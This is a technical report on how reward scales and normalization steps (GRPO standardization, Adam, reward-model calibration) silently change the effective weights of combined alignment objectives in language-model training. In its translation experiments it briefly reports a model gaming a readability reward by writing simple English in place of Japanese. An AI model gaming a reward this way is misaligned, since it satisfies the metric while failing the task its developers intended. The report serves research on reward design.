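# Hidden weighting from normalization when alignment objectives are combined

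## How the scale of a term acts as its weight

Developers usually want a language model to do several things at once, such as help the user, refuse dangerous requests, keep to a format and not ramble. The ordinary way to train for all of these together is to score each goal separately, multiply each score by a coefficient, and add the results into one number for the training algorithm to raise. How much each goal counts depends on the scale of its score as well as its coefficient. The training code then rescales the scores with seemingly routine averages, divisors and penalties, which also affect how much each goal counts, often without anyone having decided it.

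*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) simulates a very simple case of this effect. Two independent rewards follow normal distributions with the same mean, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 5. A designer who cares equally about both gives each a coefficient of 1, so the combined reward is S = R₁ + R₂. Because the rewards are independent, their variances add, giving S a variance of 1 + 25 = 26 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. The first reward therefore correlates with the sum at 1/5.1, or 0.20, and the second at 5/5.1, or 0.98. About 4% of the sum's variance comes from the first reward and 96% from the second. For two responses drawn at random, the sum agrees with the second reward's ranking 94% of the time and with the first reward's ranking 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

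### Nominal and effective weight

The coefficient that a designer writes in front of a term is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is the share of influence the term has on the update or the output once scales, averages and normalization have acted. The distinction is older than language models. People who build exams and league tables add up marks in the same way and ran into the same trouble, and Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace one definition of effective weight to work by Stanley and Wang in psychometrics in 1968. For a weighted sum S = Σ wₖRₖ, it gives term k the share

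wₖ · Cov(Rₖ, S) / Var(S)

where the covariance measures how far the term and the sum rise and fall together. These covariance shares add to 1, because the covariances of the parts with S add up to the covariance of S with itself, which is just its variance. In the example they are 1/26 and 25/26.

Components can contribute unequally to a sum even when their spreads are equal. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally, and who first standardizes all three (subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation). If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, the covariance shares are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others. The gap is wider under Paruolo and colleagues' preferred measure, which in a linear case like this one reduces to the squared correlation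 with the total. That is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) gives the general result that a standardized component with the same coefficient as the rest contributes more variance the more it correlates with them.

Shares can also fall below zero. Take the 1-and-5 case again, but suppose the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, as a reward for finishing tasks and a reward for caution might. The variance of the sum is now 21, the first reward's share is −7% and the second's is 107%. Responses that do better on the first goal tend to get a lower total, so training towards the total works against that goal even though its nominal weight is 1. Because shares can be negative, Paruolo and colleagues object that a covariance share cannot be read as a piece of the variance. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items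 Does and Does Not Accomplish*, goes further and proves that a component has an unambiguous contribution of its own only if the components are uncorrelated. The covariance share is therefore a convention for dividing up the overlap, but it is still useful because a negative share is a clear warning that training towards the total works against a goal.

### From scores to updates

Most of these terms arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses, from people or from another AI system, and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model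 scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as with code or mathematics, a test result can replace the reward model's score.

The adjustment follows the policy gradient. For a response y to a prompt x, the parameters θ move in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than a baseline such as the average score. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Because A multiplies the whole gradient, the scale of the rewards directly affects the size of the update unless an intermediate step removes that scale.

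In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper and that many laboratories and researchers now use, something does. The policy writes G responses to the same prompt, which together form a group, and the advantage of response i is its standardized reward within that group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token of the response gets the same Aᵢ. Standardization removes both the level and the scale of the rewards. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the extreme case of a group of two, where the standardized values (with the usual population formula) are +1 and −1 whatever the gap between the raw scores. A difference of 0.001 therefore produces the same advantages as a difference of 10.

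GRPO in this form takes a single reward. According to *DVAO* (2026), the usual way to combine several rewards is to take a weighted sum with hand-set coefficients and standardize the total. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this with seven rewards for writing code, using coefficients that range from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test.

In practice, developers also add two other kinds of term to the sum. One is the KL penalty, which is multiplied by the KL coefficient β and grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The other is a steering vector, a direction that a developer adds to a model's internal activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Steering involves no training, and the vector's magnitude serves as its coefficient.

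### Factors on everything and factors on one thing

Multiplying one term of a combined objective by a factor changes the trade-off between goals, whereas multiplying every term by the same factor changes only the step size. Suppose the objective is w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ and c > 1. Multiplying the whole objective by c makes the gradient c times larger and keeps its direction. Multiplying only L₁ by c turns the gradient towards that of L₁.

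*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single weight on all tasks is interchangeable with the learning rate under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain optimizer that moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient. Separate weights on the tasks amount to a separate learning rate for each one. In the method of *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch* (2026), which computes task weights from the losses, multiplying every loss by the same constant similarly leaves the normalized weights unchanged, at least on a single batch.

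Dividing by a shared number preserves the balance between terms only if it applies to all of them. GRPO uses the same divisor for every reward on a prompt, but the standard version keeps the KL penalty outside the advantage, so the divisor shifts the balance between the rewards as a group and the penalty.

People usually train language models with Adam or a close variant rather than plain SGD, and Adam treats the two kinds of factor very differently. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v, and moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. Kingma and Ba (2014) point out in *Adam* that multiplying the gradient by c multiplies m by c and v by c², so c cancels in m/√v. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same property when it treats a learning-rate correction for gradient size,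 which its theory recommends under SGD, as unnecessary under Adam.

Adam cancels a factor shared by all terms, but a factor on only one term still affects the update. Suppose Adam keeps no running averages, so that m is the current gradient and √v is its absolute value. If one goal contributes a gradient of +1 to a parameter and another contributes −2, the total is −1 and Adam moves the parameter by one learning rate. Multiplying both goals by 3 changes the total to −3 but leaves the step the same. Multiplying only the first goal by 3 changes the total to +1, so the parameter moves the same distance in the opposite direction.

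Elich and colleagues found that Adam cancels a single task's weight in one part of their vision networks. These networks have a shared trunk and a separate output head for each task. Only one task's gradient reaches each head, so that task's weight cancels there, but it does not cancel in the trunk. In effect, a language model trained on several rewards has only a trunk, because every reward acts on the same parameters. The weights would cancel, however, if the developer gave each objective its own Adam optimizer. In a toy experiment with two depth-estimation tasks, Elich and colleagues enlarged one loss tenfold and shrank the other. With separate optimizers, the updates matched those of the unscaled run throughout the network, but with a single Adam they did not. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states that weighting the gradients has no effect when each task has a separate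 Adam.

Common factors also don't cancel exactly. Cancellation assumes that the small constant Adam adds to its denominator is negligible and, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) specifies, that the factor stays constant over all training steps. A factor that changes from step to step doesn't fully cancel, because Adam's running averages combine gradients that were scaled differently.

### Weights that move

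That second condition matters because the divisors in reinforcement learning are not constant. GRPO computes a new standard deviation for each prompt. Hu and colleagues correctly note that this divisor scales all the rewards on a prompt equally and so preserves their relative weights, but those weights can still change across prompts. Suppose that the responses to one prompt differ only in a safety reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the responses to another differ only in helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 1. GRPO divides the first group by 0.1 and the second by 1. The ratio of the coefficients is the same in both groups, yet over the batch a point of safety now counts ten times as much as a point of helpfulness. Adam cannot undo this, because it receives only the batch's total gradient. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that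 with a single right-or-wrong reward, GRPO in the idealized case maximizes a monotone rescaling of the probability of a correct answer, so the goal on each prompt is still to answer correctly. However, the division does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

The effective weights would drift even without a divisor, because the spread of the rewards changes as the model does. A reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Hu and colleagues give a nominal weight of 0.60 to passing all tests and 0.25 to running without errors. Before training, their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, passes all tests on 1.75% of the test problems and produces code that runs on 61.4%. At those rates, pooled across problems, the weighted pass reward has a standard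 deviation of 0.08 and the weighted run reward has one of 0.12, so the term with the smaller coefficient varies about one and a half times as much. For the 7-billion-parameter model, which starts out passing 14.9% and running 80.7%, the figures are 0.21 and 0.10, so the term with the larger coefficient varies more. The same coefficients therefore produce different effective weights for the two models.

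The step size can still cause problems. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found in its ablations that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference in one setting, but where rewards were highly concentrated, the tiny divisor inflated the gradients and destabilized training. This failure is different from a shifted trade-off, but the two are easy to confuse when the only evidence is a worse final score.

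### Hidden from whom, and in which units

The designer in the 1-and-5 case may have chosen the right weights. Paruolo and colleagues observe that the ratio of two nominal weights is a rate of substitution, which sets how many points of one component make up for the loss of one point of another. Equal weights trade the two rewards point for point. If both rewards measure the same thing, such as minutes of the user's time saved, that may be exactly what the designer wants. The second reward then dominates because responses really do differ more on it, so no weighting is hidden.

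If the points are arbitrary, their scale carries no information about how much each reward matters. Elich and colleagues mention the choice between measuring depth in centimetres and in metres, which changes an error a hundredfold without changing the importance of depth. A designer combining two reward models with unrelated scales probably meant to trade a typical improvement in one for a typical improvement in the other. In standard deviations, however, the effective ratio is 1 to 5, so a response must be five standard deviations above average on the first reward to make up for being one below average on the second. In shares of variance, the ratio is 1 to 25. Both ratios describe the same sum as the 1 to 1 ratio of the coefficients.

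A weight is hidden only relative to the units the designer was thinking in, so a claim that a particular normalization distorts the objective is incomplete unless it names those units. Naming them resolves much of the apparent disagreement. For example, Hu and colleagues say that GRPO preserves the relative weights of the rewards, while Ichihara and colleagues, who prove a theorem relating each reward to the GRPO advantage, say that it neglects rewards with low variance. The first claim is true when rewards are measured in points, and the second is true when they are measured in standard deviations.

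### What would count as evidence

The arithmetic shows only how strongly each goal influences the policy at a given moment, not where training ends up. A goal with a 4% share may still improve if nothing opposes it, and once the policy has little left to gain on the dominant reward, that reward's spread shrinks and the neglected one becomes dominant. Showing that a scaling choice matters requires runs that differ only in that choice and end in different behaviour, preferably measured by something other than the rewards themselves.

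Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. The first arm added the rewards and standardized the total, while the second standardized each reward before adding them. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, the first arm raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one sample translation, the model returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. The second arm ended with readability at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, used as an outside judge, preferred the first arm's translations to the untrained model's in 35.6% of comparisons and the second arm's in 68.8%.

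That difference in behaviour is large and hard to attribute to noise, but the two arms differ in more than the trade-off. The sum of two uncorrelated standardized rewards has a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1, so the second arm also has larger advantages overall. Adam mostly cancels the effect of this increase, but it still gives the rewards more weight relative to a KL penalty. The choice of optimizer can also confound such comparisons. Elich and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for every method, yet on one street-scene benchmark the best weighting method under Adam was not the best under SGD. Nor can two runs with the same coefficients show whether the new normalization is better or the coefficients were wrong for the old one. In the 1-and-5 case, multiplying the first reward by 5 restores the balance without changing the normalization. Separating the two explanations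 requires a third run with the original normalization and retuned weights.

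## Adding the scores of several reward models

A designer who knows the scale of each reward can adjust the coefficients to compensate. Learned reward models are harder to correct because nobody chooses their scales, and accuracy, the usual measure of their quality, doesn't depend on scale. Developers still often train one reward model per goal and add the scores, partly because a single network trained for all the goals tends to do worse. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness frequently underperform models trained for only one.

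### Where the scale comes from

Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Training minimizes the loss −log σ(d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding the same amount C(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x leaves this loss unchanged. The zero point of the scores is therefore arbitrary and can differ between prompts.

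The gap between two responses' scores does have a unit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, treats it as the log-odds that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and a gap of 3 to 95%. The spread of a well-fitted reward model's scores therefore reflects how predictably people choose, which may have little to do with how much the goal matters. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each labeler would pick the more popular response 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6. For a goal on which labelers agree 90% of the time, the same calculation gives a gap of 2.9.

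Two reward models can be equally accurate and still have scores with different spreads. Suppose 73% of annotators favour the better response on every helpfulness pair, so that the score gap between responses is always about 1. On harmlessness, suppose 96% favour the better response on half of the pairs and annotators split evenly on the rest, so that the gaps are 3.2 and 0. A perfectly fitted model of either goal predicts an annotator's choice 73% of the time, but the root-mean-square gap is 1.0 for helpfulness and 2.2 for harmlessness. If the developer adds the two scores with equal nominal weights and they are uncorrelated, harmlessness accounts for 84% of the variance of the sum.

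Now suppose the developer trains the helpfulness model for longer and its gaps grow from 1 to 3. The ranking of responses and the accuracy stay the same, but helpfulness now supplies 64% of the variance. The average log loss on new comparisons rises from 0.58 to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score. A developer who looks only at accuracy would miss this. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) found the same problem in real ratings from 1,394 people, some of whom stretch the rating scale while others compress it. Correcting for each person's slope and offset lowered the log loss by 5.7% but left accuracy at 68.34%.

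Longer training widens the gaps between scores because a response has often won every comparison it appears in. The loss then keeps falling as that response's score rises, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that the best-fitting score can be infinite. In practice, the spread of scores depends on when the developer stops training and on any regularization. A single pass over shuffled comparisons was enough to overfit InstructGPT's reward model. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports volatile scores during training and adds a loss term that pulls them towards zero.

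The training data and the loss also affect the spread of scores. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the learned gap between two responses grows linearly with N, the number of responses annotators choose from. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tried a loss that requires a wider gap, or margin, between the scores of responses that annotators rated as clearly different. The helpfulness model's accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones, but its scores split towards two extremes.

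### Ways to rescale the scores

Each of the common transformations makes the total insensitive to some arbitrary feature of the scores and discards some information in exchange.

| Transformation | What no longer affects the result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Centring: subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt | Any offset C(x) | How good the responses to a prompt are overall |
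| Standardizing on a fixed set of responses | One offset and one positive factor for the whole model | The log-odds unit |
| Standardizing on each batch | The same, even if they drift during training | The log-odds unit and any change in spread during training |
| Clipping to a range | How far a score lies outside the range | Differences beyond the limits |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | Any offset C(x) | Most differences among responses well above the reference |
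| Ranks or quantiles among responses to the same prompt | Any increasing transformation | The size of every gap |

Centring assumes that the reference responses to different prompts are about equally good. Centring alone doesn't change the trade-off between goals, because it subtracts the same amount from the score of every response to a given prompt.

Standardizing treats a typical difference on one goal as equal in value to a typical difference on another. The standard deviation depends on which responses the developer uses to compute it, and pooling responses to many prompts includes the arbitrary offsets. Suppose two reward models both have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, but only the first model's offsets vary between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2. Its pooled standard deviation is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, so dividing by it gives the first model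 less than half of the second's influence on any given prompt. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before pooling avoids this problem.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) normalized its reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a fixed set of responses from the starting language model. Such a set can go out of date as the policy changes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all. Recomputing the standard deviation on each batch, or on each group as in GRPO, adjusts to the policy as it changes, but it also changes the trade-off between goals. For example, once nearly all responses are safe, it magnifies the small safety differences that remain.

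Scores on the same range can still have different spreads. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) scored image captions from 0 to 1 for correctness, coverage and linguistic quality, but still standardized each reward before applying the weights. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves the scores from its helpfulness and harmlessness models unchanged and balances the two goals through their gradients, starting from weights of one half.

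Clipping assumes that very high or low scores are unreliable, or that differences beyond the limit don't matter. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives some support for the first assumption. It compares preference scores with win rates judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two rise together until the score reaches about 0.8, after which the relationship weakens. A clipping limit means little unless the scores have a meaningful zero and unit, so clipping makes sense only after centring or standardizing them.

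The log-sigmoid transformation, log σ(r − r_ref), uses reward scores in their original log-odds units, and its effect depends on those units. When a response scores d above the reference, the slope is 1 − σ(d), the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the reference. A goal's effective weight per point of raw score is therefore 0.9 at d = −2.2, where the response would probably lose to the reference, and 0.1 at d = 2.2, where it would probably win. However, the transformation doesn't correct an inflated scale. Far below the reference, the slope is close to 1 for every reward model, so a model whose score gaps have tripled through overtraining counts three times as much there.

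Adding ranks instead of raw scores requires only that each reward model order the responses correctly. But a near tie between two adjacent responses then counts as much as a wide gap, and a response's value depends on which other responses the policy generated.

### One pair of responses

Suppose response A scores 1 point above the reference on helpfulness and 0.5 above it on safety. Response B is more cautious and scores 1.5 below the reference on helpfulness and 2 above it on safety. Across all responses to the prompt, both scores are normally distributed around the reference, with a standard deviation of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Both objectives have a nominal weight of 1.

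| Total | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred scores | 1.50 | 0.50 | A |
| Standardized scores | 0.83 | 1.50 | B |
| Log-sigmoid scores | −0.79 | −1.83 | A |
| Quantiles | 1.32 | 1.29 | A, narrowly |

Standardizing reverses the order because it divides A's helpfulness lead of 2.5 points by 3 but leaves B's safety lead of 1.5 points unchanged. The log-sigmoid total is higher for A for a reason unrelated to the spreads. If judgements of the two goals are independent, this total is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference on both goals. That probability is 46% for A and 16% for B. B is probably less helpful than the reference, and extra safety cannot make up for that. The quantile totals are almost equal because an exceptionally high safety score raises B's quantile little more than a high one would.

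The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the reward models' calibration. If overtraining had tripled the helpfulness gaps, the correct figures would be 36% for A and 33% for B.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

InstructGPT used a single reward model, so the scale of the scores mattered only relative to the KL penalty and a term that preserved skills from pretraining. OpenAI shifted all the scores by one constant so that responses written by labelers averaged 0. It did not rescale the scores, so the effective weight of the KL penalty depended on how widely they varied.

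Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2, but it chose between their scores instead of adding them. It used the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then converted the chosen scores, which were between 0 and 1, back to log-odds, standardized them and subtracted the KL penalty.

With this rule, helpfulness doesn't affect the score of a response below the safety threshold, and safety doesn't affect the score of a response above it if the prompt is untagged. *Llama 2* includes an example response explaining how to set up a Ponzi scheme, which scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. On an untagged prompt, a response with those scores would receive its helpfulness score of 0.98.

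Scale still matters with the switch. A fixed threshold needs a meaningful zero point, which comparisons alone do not provide. Meta trained its safety model with an extra loss term for telling safe from unsafe responses, which raised the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. Meta also standardized the two kinds of score together, so if one model's scores have a wider spread, the prompts where that model's scores are used still have more influence on training.

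### Testing the log-sigmoid sum

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from the goal of producing responses that are preferred to a reference on every property. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both responses have the same total raw log-odds, but training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other by about 1.8.

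To test the idea, they used Anthropic's comparison data, with 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each goal, then used both models to train PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, for 20,000 steps with several KL penalty strengths. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores. They tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. They also tested best-of-k sampling, which uses no reinforcement learning. It draws up to 191 responses and keeps the one with the highest combined score.

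A response counted as a win only if a larger evaluator model scored it above the starting model's median on both goals. The transformed sum produced wins more often than the best weighted sum at all levels of drift from the starting model. It also did so in best-of-k sampling, where the policy has little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models.

The baseline's weights were tuned, so a poor choice of weights cannot easily explain the difference. However, the test favours the log-sigmoid because success was defined as doing well on both goals, which is what the transformation is designed to achieve. A designer willing to trade one goal for the other might rank the methods differently.

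The log-sigmoid sum has no coefficients, but the choice of reference score has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues used the median score as the reference for both goals where equal weights had worked best for the baseline. For reinforcement learning, where the baseline had worked best with a helpfulness weight of 0.6, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the slope of the log-sigmoid at a median response is then 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.50 for harmlessness.

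In ablations on helpfulness alone, centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference. The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 made results worse, as one would expect if arbitrary offsets determine which prompts stop contributing first.

### Testing ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more trustworthy than the gaps between them. GOPO replaces GRPO's standardized rewards with evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best response in a group to −2 for the worst. In a group of eight, the advantages of neighbouring responses always differ by 0.57.

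GOPO was used to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 compared the results with those of GRPO at the same training step. For the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summarization and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the step and the sampling temperature. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps.

Some of that speed may come from GOPO's larger advantages. Their mean square is 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)), which is 1.71 for a group of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. The reward term is therefore about 31% larger relative to the KL penalty, and Choi and colleagues connect the larger updates with faster drift from the reference model. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the gain comes from the ranks. The experiments used one reward at a time. Ranking responses separately on several goals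 and adding the ranks would give every goal the same spread on every prompt (ties aside), but these results don't show whether that is an improvement.

### When a wide spread means confidence

Scaling reward models' scores to the same spread can increase the influence of a poor model. A model's scores may be close together because it cannot distinguish better responses from worse ones, and there is evidence that rankings are more reliable when the gap between scores is wide. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which derives scores from the language model's own probabilities, reports accuracies of 54% and 55% on two sets of pairs with small gaps, and 61% and 63% on two sets with large gaps.

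A calibrated model that is right 55% of the time has score gaps of 0.2, and one that is right 90% of the time has score gaps of 2.2. In a raw sum, the better model therefore has eleven times the influence. Standardizing the scores gives both models equal influence, which raises the weaker model's relative influence elevenfold.

A reward that is already near its maximum causes a similar problem. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses a harmlessness reward that averages 0.999 out of 1 before training. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.032, so standardizing them would multiply the differences between them by more than 30. The scores come from a toxic-language classifier, which doesn't detect polite compliance with a dangerous request, so the magnified differences would mostly reflect wording.

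This objection applies only where the spread of a model's scores tracks its confidence. Overtraining breaks that link, and changes to the loss can too. Meta found its reward models well calibrated against human ratings overall, but it called for more work on calibration after its margin experiment produced extreme scores. Developers sometimes also want the spread to reflect how strong a preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains reward models to give wider gaps to stronger preferences, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tests a loss that gives pairs more weight when annotators reported a larger difference. Standardizing all of a model's scores together preserves the relative sizes of these gaps, whereas converting the scores to ranks discards them.

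Calibrating each model on comparisons it has not seen, by multiplying its scores by the factor that minimizes the log loss, removes accidental scale but keeps the information about confidence. The factor is about one third for the overtrained helpfulness model and 1 for a weak but calibrated model, whose small gaps therefore stay small. Raj applies a related correction to each rater and reports one reinforcement-learning test. In that test, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence from the reference model reached 1.0, and training on the corrected reward did not. Calibration puts every score in the same unit, the log-odds of an annotator's choice, but it does not determine how important each goal is. A developer who thinks safety should count ten times as much as helpfulness still has to set that weight explicitly.

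## Normalizing after the rewards are added

Developers who train on several rewards with GRPO usually add the rewards first, then standardize the total. *GDPO* (2026) also describes this sum-then-normalize order. It keeps the designer's trade-off in raw points on any one prompt, but it can also make a tiny bonus count as much as a correct answer.

### From one total to several effective weights

Let rᵢₖ be response i's score on reward k. The training code multiplies each score by its coefficient λₖ and adds the results to get a total, Sᵢ = Σ λₖrᵢₖ. GRPO then standardizes these totals within the group, dividing by their standard deviation, σ_S. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations also add a small constant to σ_S, such as the 10⁻⁴ in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026).

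The effective weights appear once each score is in standardized form. If σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k within the group, then zᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − mean(rₖ)) / σₖ is the number of standard deviations by which response i is above average on that reward. The average total is the weighted sum of the average scores, so

Sᵢ − mean(S) = Σ λₖ(rᵢₖ − mean(rₖ)) = Σ λₖσₖzᵢₖ

Dividing by σ_S gives the advantage:

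Aᵢ = Σ (λₖσₖ / σ_S) · zᵢₖ

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a theorem. Every standardized reward has a standard deviation of 1, so λₖσₖ/σ_S is the effective weight of reward k in standard deviations. In the ratio between two effective weights, σ_S cancels, leaving λ₁σ₁ to λ₂σ₂. Within a group, dividing by σ_S therefore neither causes nor corrects an imbalance between rewards.

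The divisor depends on all the rewards, because σ_S² is the sum of the variances and covariances of the weighted rewards. Hu and colleagues give an example with three rewards in which the variance of the largest one makes up 91% of that sum. Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the numerator but computes the divisor from correlations, which don't depend on scale. In their coding experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model passed all tests on 24.1% of 228 problems with CorrGRPO and 15.8% with ordinary GRPO. Both methods weight the rewards identically on any one prompt, so if the gain is real, it must come from the overall size of the updates or from how much each prompt counts.

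### Which reward the advantage follows

Ichihara and colleagues' theorem describes the same imbalance through correlations. With all coefficients equal to 1 and a very large group, the correlation between reward k and the GRPO advantage is

Corr(Rₖ, A) = (σₖ² + Xₖ) / (σ_S σₖ)

where Xₖ is the sum of reward k's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xₖ is zero and the formula reduces to σₖ/σ_S, which is the effective weight derived above.

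When rewards are correlated, the two measures can have opposite signs. If the earlier rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a correlation of −0.5, the first reward has an effective weight of 0.22, but its correlation with the advantage is −0.33. GRPO gives the first reward a positive weight, but the second reward tends to fall when the first rises, and its larger weight more than offsets the first reward's contribution. Multiplying the two numbers gives the covariance share of −7%.

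Subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so the theorem's result comes from adding the rewards. Ichihara and colleagues prove the same result for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so removing the division doesn't help a neglected reward.

MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, an order called normalize-then-sum in this report. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards), regardless of their original scales.

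### A test with three noisy rewards

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the methods on a bandit, a problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among options called arms and receives random rewards. Each of the 50 arms had its own average payoff, μ, and gave three rewards, each equal to μ plus noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for the first reward, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. A tenth of the first reward was also subtracted from the second. Over 5,000 steps, with groups of eight and five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the second and third rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner.

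These rewards don't conflict, because an arm with a high μ is better on all three on average. The first reward varies most only because it is the noisiest. If the policy chooses all arms equally often, the raw sum has a standard deviation of 2.9 from real differences between arms and 9.1 from noise, a ratio of 0.3. Standardizing each reward first raises the ratio to 2.3. MO-GRPO does better here because it gives more weight to the most precise reward. Standardizing would make results worse with a weak reward model whose scores have a narrow spread.

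### Translation into Japanese and Chinese

The translation experiments, by contrast, involve a real conflict between accuracy and readability. Ichihara and colleagues measured accuracy with BLEURT, a learned metric, and readability with jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. The Llama results given earlier come from a test of three models with about 3 billion parameters each, and GPT-4o-mini judged all three.

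| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Judge's preference over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
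| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy for all three models, as the theorem predicts. Among texts of the same genre, the Llama model's readability scores vary 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as its BLEURT scores. The harm was greatest for Llama, which wrote simple English instead of Japanese. For the other two models, the judge still preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's.

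The judge's preferences don't follow the rewards closely. MO-GRPO barely changed either score for Qwen, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The translations must have changed in some way that neither reward measures, so the judge's preference is weak evidence of how the two rewards were balanced.

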